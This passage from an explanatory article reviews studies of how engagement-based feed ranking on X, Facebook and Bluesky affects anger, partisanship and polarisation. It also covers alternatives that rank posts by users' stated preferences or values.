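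There is good evidence that the feed also followed engagement. Bouchaud and colleagues audited it using tweets from January and early February 2023, and found an amplification of -88 per cent for tweets that nobody had liked, meaning the algorithm made them much less visible. They also found that it selected more emotional tweets than the chronological feed did, which supports Milli's result with a different group of users.

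Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed Milli's data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) to see which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these 376 saw each account in each feed. Musk's account reached 94 of them in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Right-leaning accounts generally gained, while news organisations and other official accounts lost.

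The researchers then looked for characteristics associated with these gains among 2,667 accounts. Attention from Musk had the strongest association. Other things being equal, an account that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying the company gained about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than one he had not. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets, which stir up conflict, also gained. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage.

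This supports the audit's finding on divisive content, because agitating accounts gained even after the researchers adjusted for Musk's attention, and Musk's own account was only one among thousands. But the measure of agitation is rough, because a language model labelled the tweets and one researcher checked its labels on a sample of 200. Efstratiou and colleagues also say their findings are not necessarily causal. For instance, Musk may have replied mainly to accounts that were already spreading widely.

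### Lasting effects on attitudes

Participants in the audit felt worse about the other political side just after reading particular tweets. Such reactions do not necessarily build up into lasting hostility. Two large experiments found no sign that switching feeds changes affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. They surveyed these users between two weeks and three months later and found no significant effect on affective polarisation. Facebook's chronological feed had less uncivil content, which fits the audit, but more political and untrustworthy content, according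 to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). The additional political and untrustworthy content may have offset any benefit from the greater civility.

Guess and colleagues only switched the ranking off, but Gauthier and colleagues tested switching it both off and on, with 4,965 X users. Those who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people the other way had no such effect. The researchers think this is partly because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to, which could also explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost the ranking.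 But users had chosen their original feeds, so those who started on the chronological feed may have differed in other ways from those who started on the ranked one.

The two studies agree on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect close to zero on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, both when they switched the ranking on (-0.004 SD) and when they switched it off (0.002 SD). Their study shows that X's algorithm can change people's opinions on issues, at least in one direction, but not that it makes them dislike the other side more.

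A more targeted change did affect polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They kept the ranked feed but moved posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down, which changed how participants felt about the other side. One possible reason why switching the whole feed did not affect polarisation is that it changes many other things at once and may change the number of hostile posts too little to matter.

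Each of these experiments changed what a few thousand people saw while the people posting went on writing for the existing algorithm, so none could measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. If ranking makes public argument angrier by rewarding angry posts, participants in every group would have seen the angrier posts that resulted.

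## Ranking by stated preferences, from the audit's simulation to the tests of 2026

Participants in the audit had said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it, so Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on those answers, which they called the stated preference timeline. Nobody scrolled through this feed, and the researchers had not included the simulation in the analysis plan they registered in advance.

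### The simulated feed

The researchers started with the roughly twenty tweets that a participant had rated in one sitting, half from each feed. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and -1 for "no". If a tweet quoted or replied to another, they averaged the two scores. They then kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

Ties were very common. Without duplicates, a participant had about 18 tweets in the pool, and participants said "yes" to nearly two thirds of what they saw, or about 11. A typical simulated feed was therefore ten tweets drawn at random from about 11 that the participant wanted. The method mostly removed unwanted tweets and did little to pick out favourites.

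Comparing the simulation directly with the ranked feed overstates what ranking by stated preferences achieved. Half of the pool came from the chronological feed, which was less angry, so even ten tweets picked at random from the pool would have been less angry than the ranked feed. As a benchmark, the table uses half of each effect of the ranked feed, which is about what ten random tweets should show. This is an approximation, not a result from the audit, and it assumes that the few tweets in both feeds resembled the rest. All figures are differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD).

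| Measure | Ranked feed | Random ten (approximate) | Stated preference timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | -0.17 | -0.09 | -0.10 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

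The simulated feed had about a quarter as much extra anger as the ranked feed. Mixing the two feeds would have produced nearly two thirds of this reduction by itself, and participants' answers accounted for the rest. The answers still made a clear difference, because the simulated feed had less than half as much extra anger and animosity as ten tweets picked at random from the mix would have had.

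Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the simulated feed and Twitter's ranked feed in how readers felt about the other political side, so the move from -0.17 to -0.10 is weak evidence of any improvement. On this measure, the simulated feed did about as well as ten tweets chosen at random.

### The hostility that users accept

Participants tended to reject tweets that attacked their own side and accept tweets that attacked the other. The share of political tweets expressing animosity towards the reader's opponents was 34 per cent in the ranked feed and 33 per cent in the simulated feed. The overall fall in animosity came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The simulated feed had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side than either real feed.

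This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, as Milli and colleagues describe it. There, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Agan and colleagues attribute this pattern to automatic bias, which people correct when they stop to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different, because people favour their own side even when they stop to think.

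The two platforms' engagement rankings may also explain part of the contrast. Twitter's ranking doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning participants saw, whereas Facebook's favoured the user's own group. A feed based on stated preferences would then look more one-sided by comparison on Twitter, even if users of both platforms wanted similar things. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the simulated feed was also more one-sided than the chronological one.

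The researchers then subtracted half a point from the score of any tweet that the participant had judged to express out-group animosity. A hostile tweet that the participant wanted now scored 0.5, below a calm tweet they wanted but above any tweet they were indifferent to. The penalty could therefore change only the order of tweets that had previously tied.

This brought animosity to 0.25 SD below its level in the chronological feed. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents halved to 17 per cent, and readers felt slightly better about the other side than they did after the chronological feed (0.05 SD). The average stated preference, on the scale from -1 to 1, was 0.90, compared with 0.89 in the original simulation.

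The penalty for hostile tweets appears not to give users tweets they want less, partly because the survey had only three answers. Two tweets that both got a "yes" count as equally wanted, even if the participant much preferred the hostile one. A ten-point scale would produce fewer ties, and the same penalty might then rank some tweets above ones the participant wanted more. The penalty also reflects the researchers' judgment about what a good feed should contain. Participants identified the hostile tweets, but the researchers didn't ask them whether hostility should count against a tweet they wanted.

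### Objections to ranking by survey

The simulation used a pool of 18 tweets, so it cannot show whether a platform that can choose from far more would give users more or fewer posts from the other side. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil posts from the other side, but that such posts may have been rare in a pool half chosen for engagement. But if users prefer their own side's tweets, a platform with thousands of candidates could fill the whole feed with them, which was impossible with 18.

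Economists object more generally that what people say often fails to predict what they do. Besides stating aspirations, respondents may give the answer they think the researchers want. The audit's data are somewhat reassuring. The survey asked about animosity before it asked whether participants wanted tweets of that kind, and participants often said "yes" to attacks on their opponents just after labelling those tweets hostile. People trying to look high-minded would probably have said "no".

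Evidence from inside the platforms also suggests that survey answers reflect more than aspirations. Cunningham and colleagues conclude in their 2024 review that platforms can keep more users by adding survey answers about individual posts to their ranking. If the answers only described who people would like to be, ranking by them should not help keep users. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Much of this evidence comes from company staff or leaked documents, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

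Platforms have very few survey answers because they can ask about only a tiny fraction of the posts people see. But they can choose whom to ask at random, whereas a small number of very active users produce most clicks and replies. To fill the gaps, companies train models to predict how each user would answer about each post, just as they predict clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the review already used such surveys.

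But the predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it could do better in some cases. The audit's simulation used participants' actual answers. By a rough calculation, a predictor with a correlation of 0.2, choosing from the same tweets, would achieve only about a fifth of the simulation's increase in tweets that users wanted. A platform could make up some of the difference by choosing from more posts. Several platforms also told the workshop that one model may work differently for different subjects, such as cats and politics, so they may need extra survey data on the subjects where it does badly.

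Platforms can make some ranking changes without surveying users. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Two other platforms at the workshop also had special ranking rules for civic and health content. Such rules apply to the kind of posts for which the audit found that Twitter's ranking fell short of users' wishes.

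Companies may still refuse to change their ranking if people use the product less, and they have reason to worry about giving up engagement ranking entirely. When Facebook and Instagram moved users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. But Milli and colleagues propose a much smaller change, combining survey answers with engagement.

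The effect of a smaller change on engagement can also depend on how long a company measures it. In one experiment, Facebook removed several measures of quality from its ranking, including penalties for clickbait. After a month, users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than the comparison group. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" or tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months watch time had recovered and was rising. Cunningham and colleagues say companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

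These two experiments tested quality scores, which are the same for every viewer, so they are only indirect evidence about surveys. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is closer to the audit's variant. In it, moving hostile political posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared. But the experiment was short, and likes and shares don't measure time spent or advertising revenue.

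### General values and the ranked feed

Three studies published in 2026 also examined the difference between what people say they want and what feeds show them. None ranked a feed by users' answers about particular posts, so none directly repeated the audit's simulation.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected their ranked feed and posts from the accounts they followed. They also rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts, so the researchers could estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely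 to reach the ranked feed.

They compared the resulting order of values with each person's own using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly, -1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | No party difference | No party difference |
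| Values amplified by the ranked feed | -0.15 | -0.23 | -0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | Not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | Not given | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | Not given | -0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to promote posts that fitted those values less well. It favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. A second study by the same team again found a negative correlation for Democrats (-0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

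Replies are a possible cause. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and X treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, the ranking will show them more such posts and give them more chances to reply. This fits the doubt about the 2021 model, which scored a reply as almost as good a sign of value as a like. But Epstein and colleagues had very little data on replies. Of the 961 engagements recorded from 149 people, 6.8 per cent were replies, or about 65 replies in total. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

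*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), overstates the study's results when it says that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they agree with. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, and only the posts they replied to did not.

The study also differed from the audit in that participants answered questions about what matters in life, rather than what they want to read on X. A person may put caring first and still open the app for football jokes. Participants thought the ranking matched their values slightly, with average correlations of 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans. They may have failed to notice the mismatch, or the values in a post may matter less to them than its subject.

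### Letting users choose the values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people re-rank their own X feeds by Schwartz's values. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. The system multiplied each score by a weight between -1 and 1 and added up the results:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j v_j$$

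Here *v* is how strongly the post expresses a value, and *w* is how much of that value the user wants to see. The formula has the same form as the engagement formula, but the weights are the user's own and apply to the values a post expresses instead of the actions the user might take on it.

In the first experiment, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values, then saw two unlabelled versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They correctly identified which version contained more of that value 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the resulting feed. They succeeded 63 per cent of the time overall, with 73 per cent for those who had moved one slider and 62 per cent for those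 who had moved several.

People used the sliders to say what they wanted in their feeds, so the settings are a kind of stated preference. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for, not whether they liked it better or would keep using it, and each person took part in only one session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the order of posts under users' settings and X's order. They take this as a sign that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. This is weak evidence, because a random order would also be uncorrelated with X's, and a ranking by values alone ignores whether a post is interesting, recent or from a friend.

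One of their results helps interpret the study by Epstein and colleagues. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, so people's general values are only a loose guide to what they ask to see. Epstein told Stanford HAI that re-ranking feeds by users' values could make the feeds merely echo their tastes. The audit's simulation showed much the same risk in politics.

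### A field experiment on Bluesky

The largest of the three studies put new feeds in front of people for eight weeks. William Brady of Northwestern University and his co-authors published it in *Nature* as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2024 US election and randomly gave each person one of three feeds:

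- an engagement-based feed, designed to resemble those of X and Meta
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which showed less from people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely

The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other side. This supports the audit's main finding on another platform, with people who used their feed for weeks instead of rating ten tweets. But Brady's team built the engagement feed themselves, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the effect may differ in size on X or Facebook.

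The diversified feed had less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. People on the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the others. This is encouraging for platforms that fear losing activity, but two months may be too short to show whether people would leave.

In this experiment, the researchers decided what a better feed would be without using users' wishes to rank posts, and afterwards asked people how they liked the platform. It therefore tested satisfaction with a design, not ranking by stated preferences. In *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, a Kellogg Insight article from Northwestern's business school, Brady says "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That describes the reduced weight on very frequent posters, but the feed also made toxic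 posts less likely to appear, which is a decision about content, like the half-point penalty in the audit's variant. Because the feed made these changes together, the experiment cannot show which of them people enjoyed.
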